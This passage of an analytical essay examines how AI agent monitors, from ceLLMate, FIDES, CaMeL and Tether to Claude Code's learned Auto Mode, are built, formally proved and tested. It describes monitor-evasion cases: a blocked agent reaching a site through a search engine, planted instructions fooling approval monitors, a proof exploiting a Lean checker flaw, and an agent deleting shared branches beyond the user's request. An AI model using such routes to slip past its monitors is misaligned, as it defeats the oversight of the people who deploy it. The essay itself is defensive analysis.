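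*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for agents that use a web browser as a person does. A rule about clicks is useless, since a click at the same place on the screen may open an email or delete one. Rules about navigation also fail easily. One agent, blocked from going directly to a site, reached it through a search engine. ceLLMate, a browser extension, therefore checks the web requests that clicks produce. Each website supplies a map from requests to actions, such as "place order", and policies that allow, forbid or limit those actions.

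To test the extension, they assumed an attacker had fully taken over the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The extension blocked all 12, though each used actions that the policy forbade. An agent with permission to comment could still post a secret in a comment, because the extension doesn't check what comments contain. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. The extension made a series of page loads 7% to 15% slower, depending on the size of the map.

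FIDES places the check at the tool call and labels data much as APPA does. The agent may take an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced that choice, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Under these rules, one email from a stranger could block most of what the agent does next. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of recent emails, a second model without any tools writes the summary, and the first model sends it without reading it. If the next step depends on what the emails say, the design can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit. The tested version did not include this restriction.

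On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. But FIDES also completed fewer tasks. With no attacks under way, it completed an average of 50% across the four test environments, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES did 8 percentage points better than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks, which completed 42%. These results are for GPT-4o, an old model. With o1, a better one, FIDES went from 41% to 68% on travel tasks. Better models can't recover the whole loss, because some tasks conflict with the policy. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against planted instructions has to prevent.

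CaMeL, another design from 2025, checks a generated program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a second model without tools processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and applies the policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Christodorescu and colleagues see a further advantage in using a program, because standard analysis methods can examine the whole plan. But both CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send message", and an agent that only clicks and types has no such tools.

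### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies are out of reach even for a monitor that receives every step with its full meaning. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the policies that a monitor can enforce if it watches a single execution of a program and stops the program when the next step would break the rules. Such a monitor applies some test p to the steps so far, and the test has to satisfy three conditions:

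- It judges each execution on its own, without comparing it to others.
- If a finite execution τ fails, so does every continuation of τ. The monitor can't overlook a violation in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program may end first.
- If an execution σ fails, then its first i steps already fail, for some finite i. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

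Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, meaning that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's theorem is that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property. To enforce "never send a message after reading a file", a monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. It cannot enforce "every request is eventually served", because the program might still serve a request however long it has waited. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* gives another example, an average running time of three seconds, which a slow start does not rule out.

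Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, a monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing even if it stops the program.

The company's claim about destinations is a safety property, since a single forbidden request violates it. A claim that the agent reveals nothing about customers to the package libraries is not one, because whether a request reveals something depends on what the agent would have requested with different customer data. A monitor of one execution cannot observe that, so it can only enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all requests to the libraries once the agent has read customer data. Such a rule also blocks harmless work.

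FIDES controls only direct flows of data. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the email may contain nothing secret, yet anyone who sees it sent learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after it has read anything confidential.

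Schneider's monitors, which can only stop a program, are simple to combine because two of them running together enforce both policies. The company could therefore use several short monitors instead of one long one, and audit them separately. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* describes more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can also replace, suppress or insert actions. This lets them enforce some requirements that something good eventually happens, but makes them harder to combine. For more general policies, combined monitors do not necessarily enforce everything that each one enforces alone.

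### Does the complexity only move?

These techniques may merely shift complexity from code into policies and interfaces, where nobody counts it. In Schneider's own example, the rule against sending messages after reading a file takes only two states and a few lines, but somebody has to define "send". A large system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. If the definition omits one, the monitor will allow messages sent that way, even if its own code has no errors.

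The same thing happens with ceLLMate. Its map has to include every security-relevant action on a website, and someone has to update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries by hand for part of GitLab. Their rule for purchases depends on the order's total. On Amazon, the total appears on the page but not in the request, so the extension has to read the page and make sure the figure is current. A limit of $50 per order also permits two orders of $49 unless the extension counts them.

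Using a language model to choose the policy for each task puts the model back into the trusted computing base. In Meng and colleagues' tests, three leading models of the time chose exactly the right permissions for 94% to 100% of tasks, but some of their errors granted more than the task needed. The user has to confirm each choice, so the base also includes the user's attention, as it does with Claude Code's permission requests.

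CaMeL moves some of the complexity into its interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features inherited from Python make CaMeL's programs hard to analyse before they run, and recommends a special-purpose language instead.

In other cases the complexity does go away. When Singaravelu replaced the encryption library, more than 170,000 lines left the trusted base and no new policy took their place. Once the payment details were encrypted, their secrecy no longer depended on the network software. Both reductions worked because the claim did not depend on the code left out of the trusted base. Complexity moves when the claim depends on what an action means, such as whether a request is a purchase, and the monitor cannot observe that directly, because someone then has to supply the meaning.

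Moving complexity can still be worthwhile. An auditor can read 51 entries in an afternoon and test each against the website, but she could not check a browser agent's model this way. If the designer leaves those entries out when counting the trusted base, however, the count falls even though the base has not shrunk.

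## What does a formal proof of the trusted code establish?

Kemerer and Paulk's data suggest that careful readers may miss nearly half of a program's defects, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A formal proof can cover every input. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes formal proof as writing mathematical statements and their proofs in a language that a computer can read, so that a program, often called a proof assistant, can check them.

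For the policy engine in the running example, the statement might be:

for every request r, if the engine allows r, then the destination of r is on the approved list.

A test suite might confirm a property of the engine for ten thousand requests, while a proof derives it from the engine's code for all possible requests, including ones no tester would think of.

### What the auditor reads instead of the code

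An auditor of a proved program first checks whether the specification, the statement proved about the program, expresses the security claim. She then reads the proof's assumptions, such as that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes. She also needs a reason to trust the proof checker inside the proof assistant. She doesn't have to read the program or the proof, as long as she can run the checker herself on the version of the program that the company uses.

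Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that AI models are well suited to writing proofs, because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The proof is an untrusted proposal, like an agent's network request. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how mathematicians relied on such a checker in November 2026, when the small checker of the proof language Lean confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read.

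The classic case in systems software is seL4, the microkernel on which Biggs and colleagues based their hypothetical operating system. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification describes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, the proof at 200,000 lines and the effort at 20 person-years. The proof saves an auditor work only because a program checks it, since reading it at 150 lines an hour would take her more than 1,300 hours, far longer than reading the C code.

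Proofs used to be practical only for a small trusted base because they took so much work. The seL4 developers verified about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, verifying a 500-line proxy would take a little over one person-year, and verifying the C code of Linux 6.19 would take about 44,000 person-years.

It is harder to estimate how much a proof adds to a design that is already small. Biggs and colleagues judged that the proof itself would have eliminated 12 of the 112 Linux vulnerabilities they examined. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, a small amount of assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

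### Flaws in the checker

The checker is also software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that Lean accepted. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that Kumar produced the proof with AI assistance and that it exploited a flaw in the checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reported a short proof of a contradiction, reduced from Kumar's, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after that. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the flaw to get any theorem accepted.

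Running a proof through a second checker can help catch errors that the first one misses. Programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The independent checker nanoda, for example, did not have the July flaw. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both that flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda, which has since been fixed.

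Lean (2026) reports that its September release fixed three flaws found through adversarial testing with AI. It acknowledges that some of the flaws fixed over the summer could have misled even someone who exported the proof and checked it separately, unless they also used an outside checker such as nanoda.

Flaws in a proof checker matter little when a proof's author is honest, because an accidental mistake is unlikely to be one that a flaw lets through. They matter more when an AI model writes proofs about software meant to restrain AI models. An auditor of such proofs should run at least two independent checkers, which then belong in the trusted base as a pair, like the company's proxy and firewall.

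### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, showed that the cost of proofs had fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs, which is about 900 times that of seL4's.

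The specifications came from the fuzz tests, small programs that each pass an input to a library. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and that the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. A typical theorem is that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs that are built for the RISC-V family of processors, contain their own copies of any library they use, and run in a mathematical model of Linux.

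These theorems require trust in Rocq and in the models of the processor and Linux, but not in the compiler, because the proofs are about compiled code.

The theorems are also narrower than "this library is secure". Suppose the company's proxy used one of the libraries to read web addresses. The proof would rule out memory errors in the calls the test program makes, on inputs within the size limit. The library could still return the wrong destination, which would make the company's claim false. The proof also would not apply if the proxy ran several threads or used x86 processors, as most servers do.

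Within those limits, the proofs exposed flaws that testing had missed for years. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof has to cover such an input even though a fuzzer is unlikely to try it. In some cases, Claude patched the flaw and then proved the patched version.

If models can write proofs this long, a program's length matters less to an auditor than the length of its specification and assumptions, which the auditor still has to read. In this project a model also wrote the specifications, and Rocq cannot check whether a specification matches the test it came from. If the two don't match, a valid proof would establish the wrong statement.

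### Tether

A company could prove that its libraries never crash and still have a monitor that allows actions it should block. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, applies formal proof to the monitor itself. The system watches coding agents that run shell commands.

Tether first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds its network requests. A component called Isolate translates the recording into a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload. The policy engine, written in Lean, then decides whether to allow each action. Tether makes the file changes permanent if the engine allows every action, and discards them otherwise. The proxy releases a request only if the policy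 permits everything the command has done so far.

Like FIDES and APPA, Tether attaches security labels to data, but it labels individual files and network addresses as well as what the agent knows. In the researchers' main policy, a label has two parts:

- confidentiality, in the order Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret
- integrity, in the order Trusted < Untrusted.

The operation ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive value of each part. For example, (Public, Untrusted) ⊔ (Secret, Trusted) = (Secret, Untrusted).

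The engine's state is S = (T, P, σ). T is the label on everything the agent has read, P is its privilege level (ordinary user or administrator), and σ(r) is the label on the contents of resource r. Each abstract action changes the state by a fixed rule. The most important rules are:

- **Read r:** T becomes T ⊔ σ(r), because the agent now knows what r contains.
- **Write to r:** σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T, because the agent may write down anything it knows.
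- **Copy s to d:** σ(d) becomes σ(s), combined with a label for the folder that holds d. T does not change, because the agent has not seen the contents.
- **Upload s to a website:** the state does not change, but the policy can examine T and σ(s) before it allows the upload.

The researchers illustrate this with three commands. An agent may upload a status report to a code-hosting site, but not the company's inventory, which is labelled Sensitive. A simplified policy allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

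| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that judged each command in isolation would have to treat them alike. Tether distinguishes them because the label changed between them. Even if the agent passed the inventory through several temporary files, the label would follow it.

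Labels keep the policy short as well. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an Amazon policy language whose rules search a log of past events rather than labels on files. If m kinds of action copy data, a Dogwood policy needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns to cover every chain of up to k copies. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, which would still miss a chain of five. A single broad Dogwood rule could catch chains of any length, but it would also block harmless uploads. Tether needs one rule, which an auditor can read in a minute.

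### What the researchers proved in Lean

The first group of theorems is about the engine and holds for any policy. If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules cannot reverse the denial. If a policy requires another policy, its own rules cannot allow what the required policy forbids. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. These theorems make the policy easier to audit, because an auditor who finds a rule that denies an action does not need to search the rest of the policy for an exception.

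The second group covers the specific 24-rule policy that the researchers used in their tests. They proved seven invariants, statements that remain true however long the agent runs. One is that Secret data never reaches the agent. Another is that the policy denies every attempt to gain administrator privileges once the agent has read anything Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted. A third is that Secret data never leaves the local network.

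The core argument for the first invariant assumes that the confidentiality of T is at most Sensitive when the agent starts. Only two actions change T, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, and both replace it with T ⊔ σ(r). The policy denies both unless σ(r) is at most Sensitive. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive, so no single allowed action can raise T to Secret, and neither can a sequence of them of any length. The argument also needs the engine's theorem about required policies, because without it another rule might let the agent read a Secret file.

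A language model helped write these proofs, which is harmless because Lean checked them. When a stated invariant is false, the researchers search for a sequence of actions that breaks it and confirm in Lean that it does.

The prototype runs the same Lean definition of the engine that the theorems describe. This avoids the common weakness of proving theorems about a model of a program and then running a different program. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster version could be written in a language such as Rust and tested for agreement with the Lean version. The link between the theorems and the running engine would then depend on those tests.

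### The unproved part of Tether

All of these theorems are about sequences of abstract actions, so they do not establish that Isolate has translated the agent's commands correctly. If a command copied the inventory in a way that Isolate overlooked, the copy would keep the label Public, and the engine would allow the upload, as the theorems describe.

The researchers' declared trusted computing base consists of the host's operating-system kernel, the tracer, the driver for the disposable file layer, the network proxy, Isolate's translation, and Lean's checker, compiler and runtime. By the failure test, it also includes the hardware, the administrators, and the labels and lists of approved sites that somebody sets for each task. The labels matter especially because an unlabelled file counts as Public and Trusted in the test policy.

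| Part of Tether | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Rules of the policy engine | Proof in Lean |
| The 24-rule policy | Proof of seven invariants in Lean |
| Isolate's translation | Fuzzing and attacks by an AI agent |
| Tracer, file layer, proxy and host kernel | Assumed, though the tests of Isolate also exercise them |
| Lean's checker, compiler and runtime | Assumed |
| Initial labels and lists of sites | Whoever sets them up has to check them |

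The proved core, with 11 kinds of action and 24 rules, is far smaller than the host kernel. The trusted computing base would probably grow in normal use, because the prototype decrypts web traffic only for simulated sites. To inspect traffic to real sites, a company might add a proxy that decrypts everything the agent sends, and the company would have to trust that proxy too.

Isolate is the part that most needed evidence, since it is new and the theorems depend on it. The researchers tested it by fuzzing:

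1. The fuzzer generates a random chain of file operations, for example copying one file to a second and then joining the second with a third.
2. It gives the chain directly to the policy engine, which calculates the correct labels and decision.
3. It carries out the same chain with real commands, choosing at random among the many ways that Linux offers to move data.
4. Isolate watches those commands and infers the actions, and the engine evaluates them.
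5. If the two results differ, Isolate has made a mistake.

This is a good test because it produces its own correct answers, so nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand. But the fuzzer can only use ways of moving data that its developers thought to include.

The researchers also had an AI agent attack Tether on 10 tasks, for up to 15 rounds each. Over three iterations of Isolate, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40% to 0%. The theorems do not cover Isolate, so they would have been just as true of the version that allowed 40% of attacks to succeed.

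### How Tether compared with a learned monitor

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, the learned monitor in Claude Code, by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent only did its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Auto Mode ran on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions. A false alarm here is a harmless run that the monitor blocked.

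| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False alarms, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks. Across both benchmarks, Auto Mode blocked 91.6% by default and 89.2% with Tether's policy. With that policy, Auto Mode had fewer false alarms overall than Tether (3.5% against 4.7%), but it let through some requests to sites the policy did not approve. Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour a monitor cannot determine from the command line alone. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts on the same run, so an auditor could not predict its decisions from its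 rules.

The perfect score may overstate how well the policy would work at a new company, because the researchers refined the policy by trying successive drafts on benchmark runs. They set the labels and lists for each task without using information about the harmful side tasks, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The 344 attacks also include only runs that took place entirely in the foreground and used only actions that Tether models. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require judgements about content that Tether cannot make, such as whether a change to a file that the agent may edit is malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but cannot yet follow internally.

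The paper does not state what these percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all the runs the researchers could replay, the perfect score applies to 35.5% of runs in the first benchmark and only 6.4% in the second. A company whose agents use databases every day would have to either stop ordinary work or leave some of it untracked.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files and 7 were requests to undeclared sites. Blocking these 57 actions was arguably correct. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. Tether detects only that a program opened a file, so it has to treat the file as read by the agent. No proof about the policy engine can close this semantic gap between opening a file and using its contents.

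### Policy, engine or implementation

"Formally verified" can mean very different things, depending on what was proved. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, has a supervisor that checks each outgoing request against a policy. It also has a policy prover that checks whether the policy's permissions, including any access that outside service providers contribute, stay within limits the operator has set. If a developer added a broad new entry to the approved list, such a tool could show that the list now exceeded the company's limit.

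The policy prover checks the policy but not the supervisor, so a bug in the supervisor could still let through a request that the policy forbids. As Sistla and colleagues point out, the prover also analyzes only one action at a time. In their version of the three-command example for OpenShell, the policy allows all three commands because it cannot record that the report now contains the inventory.

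Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents another tool for proving policies, this one for rules written in a small language called CEL. In its example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production, and an agent rewrites it more compactly. If the agent leaves out a pair of brackets, the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. A few tests on port 80 would not reveal the mistake, but the tool checks whether the two rules agree in every case.

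*Agenra* proves more of the engine. A compiled Lean program checks each tool call before the surrounding Python code carries it out, and the proofs are about the functions that run. The paper studies authority that an agent can use up, such as permission to send one email. Changing such permissions can have surprising effects. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the monitor searches the permissions in that order. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

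Lean can certify that a change of this kind preserves every workflow that the old policy allowed. In a test on 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved their workflows and none of the 30 that did not. The certificate does not show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the email limit from one to two preserves every old workflow but also allows a second email.

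Agenra's proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean, the declared effects of each tool, or Lean's compiler and runtime. They also assume that calls arrive one at a time. The barrier between the agent and the monitor is ordinary Python, which does not isolate arbitrary Python code. This barrier may be enough for an agent that can only propose tool calls, but a coding agent that runs its own programs would need a separate sandbox.

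| System | What somebody proved | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | The policy stays within the operator's limits | The supervisor, the sandbox and the model of permissions |
| Agenra | Properties of the running engine, and that certified changes preserve workflows | Python translation, tool declarations, Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Tether | Properties of the engine, and seven invariants of one policy | Isolate, tracer, proxy, host kernel and Lean |
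| seL4 (original proof) | The C code matches its specification | Compiler, assembly code and hardware |
| The 123 libraries | Compiled test programs have no memory errors on inputs of limited size | Models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq |

None of the three agent monitors has a proof that covers the whole path from the model's output to its effect on the world. The two projects in the last rows have proofs about code much closer to the hardware, but those proofs are not about agents. A company could in principle combine the approaches by running a proved policy in a proved engine on a proved kernel. It would then also have to prove that the parts fit together, for instance that every request passes through the engine.

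### Wrong specifications and false assumptions

The main objection to relying on proofs is that the proved statement may not be what anyone wanted. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first write down how the software should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

A proof that an engine enforces its policy correctly cannot show that the policy contains every rule it needs. *Agenra* gives an example in which an agent is supposed to remove the private fields from a report and email the rest to Alice. The first policy allowed only public data to leave, but this also let the agent send Alice any other public text. The researchers added a rule that the email's body must come from the program that removes private fields. An attacker's document could still pass through that program and reach Alice in place of the report, so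 they needed a further rule about where the program's input came from. The engine enforced each version of the policy correctly, even when a rule was missing.

A specification can be much simpler than what it describes. An auditor may struggle to work out the combined effect of 24 interacting rules, but she can decide fairly easily whether Secret data should stay on the local network. Stating the invariant separately also gives the company a second chance to catch a mistake, since an error in the rules will usually make the proof fail. This check is less reliable if the same person or model writes both the rules and the invariant and misunderstands the requirement.

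Specifications can also serve many programs. The project on 123 libraries reused existing fuzz tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* goes further and proposes that people define a specification generator once for a whole type of task. Theorem used this to translate material from Rocq to Lean and check the results, and reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. Translation suits the method because every translation must mean the same as the original. The method also suits the claim that no request leaves for an unapproved destination, which can apply unchanged to every agent in the company. Nobody has a general definition of harm to put into the generator, so the method doesn't suit a claim that an agent's code changes are harmless.

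Writing the rules down helps even if nobody completes a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow. When Claude Mythos 5 had to work out the rules from the code, it rediscovered 8 of the bugs by writing informal proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found all 21 with informal proofs and 20 with code review. This probably overstates the benefit for an auditor, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug had broken. But it suggests that people still have to state what a program is for, because a model often fails to infer it.

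The other half of the objection concerns unproved assumptions. Proofs about other software routinely assume that compilers and operating systems work correctly, but the same project found previously unknown flaws in the Rust compiler and in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. eBPF is relevant here because Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing Tether's slow tracer with one based on it.

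Defenders of formal proof can answer that every system has such assumptions and that a proof at least requires somebody to list them. Developers can then remove some of these assumptions, as Anthropic and Theorem did by proving compiled code. This is a fair reply, but the gain for a particular claim may be limited. If the company proved the compiled code of its proxy and policy engine, it would have strong evidence for two of the eleven parts on which its claim about destinations depends, but not for the other nine, which include the host kernel, the approved list and the administrators.

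## What if the monitor is itself a learned model?

Even if the proxy and policy engine were proved correct, they would let the company's coding agent delete a colleague's work, because the code server is on the approved list. Whether such a deletion is harmful depends on what the user asked for, and a list of destinations doesn't record that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had named those branches.

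Developers often write rules that depend on meaning. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions in plain English. A language model identified 870 security rules, of which only about 4% to 16% matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. A built-in control can block a named command, but enforcing a rule against putting customer secrets in logs requires something that can recognise a secret. A developer could write extra code to check some of the unmatched rules, so Yan's figures don't show that all of them need a learned monitor.

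Claude Code's Auto Mode, the learned monitor that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, uses fixed rules to allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project. It sends most other actions to a language model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, which might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

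### A probabilistic trusted base

If the company lets a learned monitor decide which actions go ahead, the monitor becomes part of the trusted computing base for any claim that depends on its judgement. In December 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues argued that this makes the base probabilistic. Unlike kernels and conventional reference monitors, which behave predictably, a language model may give different answers to the same question. They gave three reasons why this undermines security guarantees.

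First, a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. The risk grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary code can limit the attempts. Claude Code, for example, stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would then be 3% in three attempts and 18% in 20. But if the monitor missed 17% of attacks, the chance would be 43% in just three attempts, so the monitor still has to be accurate even when attempts are limited.

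Conventional software has exploitable flaws too, as Artifactory did, but programmers can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. Changing a learned monitor may fix some errors and introduce others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened Auto Mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version was clearly better overall, but because it also made new errors, an audit of one version does not carry over to the next.

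Christodorescu and colleagues' second reason is that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. Such a proof would also need a formal statement of the rule, and the company uses a model because nobody could write the rule down.

Proofs can still cover the system around the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa and Kohno, 2026) represents the model as an oracle, which the proof treats as a black box, and defines security as a game against an attacker. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses the measured error rates of learned components to calculate an upper bound on the probability that an agent's actions break a policy.

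In their example, an agent tries to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or 59%, if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 45% + 25% = 70% if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method does not assume independence, so it would use the higher figure and block the request. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the error rates, and the researchers assume that attackers cannot influence the errors.

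The third reason challenges that assumption. Language models represent text as points in a continuous space, which lets attackers search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but lead to the wrong decision. Models differ greatly in how well they resist such inputs. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested models that approve or reject payments. Small models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 obeyed instructions planted in the data, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored them. Notes optimised against Opus changed none of 640 verdicts. This suggests that the problem is less severe for the best models, but Zanolini warns that the zero results apply only to the attacks tested.

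This is the hardest of the three reasons to answer, because measuring a monitor's error rate doesn't help if an attacker can change that rate.

All three reasons also apply to the human approvers whom learned monitors often replace. People make mistakes, nobody can prove they won't, and attackers can deceive them. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers rejected a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a company that relies on engineers to approve an agent's actions already has a probabilistic trusted base.

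### Can an auditor read the weights?

An auditor can read the inference code, which runs the model, and count its lines. But the same code can run a good monitor or a useless one, depending on the weights.

A learned model can be hard to understand even if it has few weights. *AlgZoo* presents a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to understand completely. The simplest one it discusses has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers worked out from its weights that it errs about once in 13,000 tries. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they do not fully understand one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. By comparison, an auditor reading 150 lines an hour could read 432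 lines of ordinary code in about three hours.

A monitor with a billion parameters is therefore no easier to review than one with a hundred billion. Choosing the smaller one could also weaken oversight, since Zanolini's small models were easier to manipulate than the leading ones.

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes from its weights and internal activity. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) concludes that this research is still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. An auditor also needs a way to tell whether an explanation is right. Sun and Toneva note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues propose a formal framework because they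 think nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations without one.

Some popular methods train an easier-to-interpret replacement for part of the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that the replacement may learn a different internal structure from the original, and breaks down the original's parameters instead. An auditor who studied an unfaithful replacement could reach conclusions that don't apply to the original network.

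The Alignment Research Center hopes to find explanations that an algorithm can use even if no human can understand them. Its paper *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how these could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew the conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million trials in all, and multiply the results.

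Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made some progress on this approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculated the average output of simple networks from their weights, with less computation than random testing. Their methods did particularly well on rare events, but the networks were untrained. AIcrowd, which ran a contest with the centre to improve the methods, says that they break down as networks get deeper and that producing such methods for trained networks is "remarkably hard". For now, an auditor of a learned monitor has to rely mainly on tests.

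### What a clean test result establishes

Let p be the monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The probability that it misses none of n harmful actions is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. To find the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves possible at 95% confidence, the auditor solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

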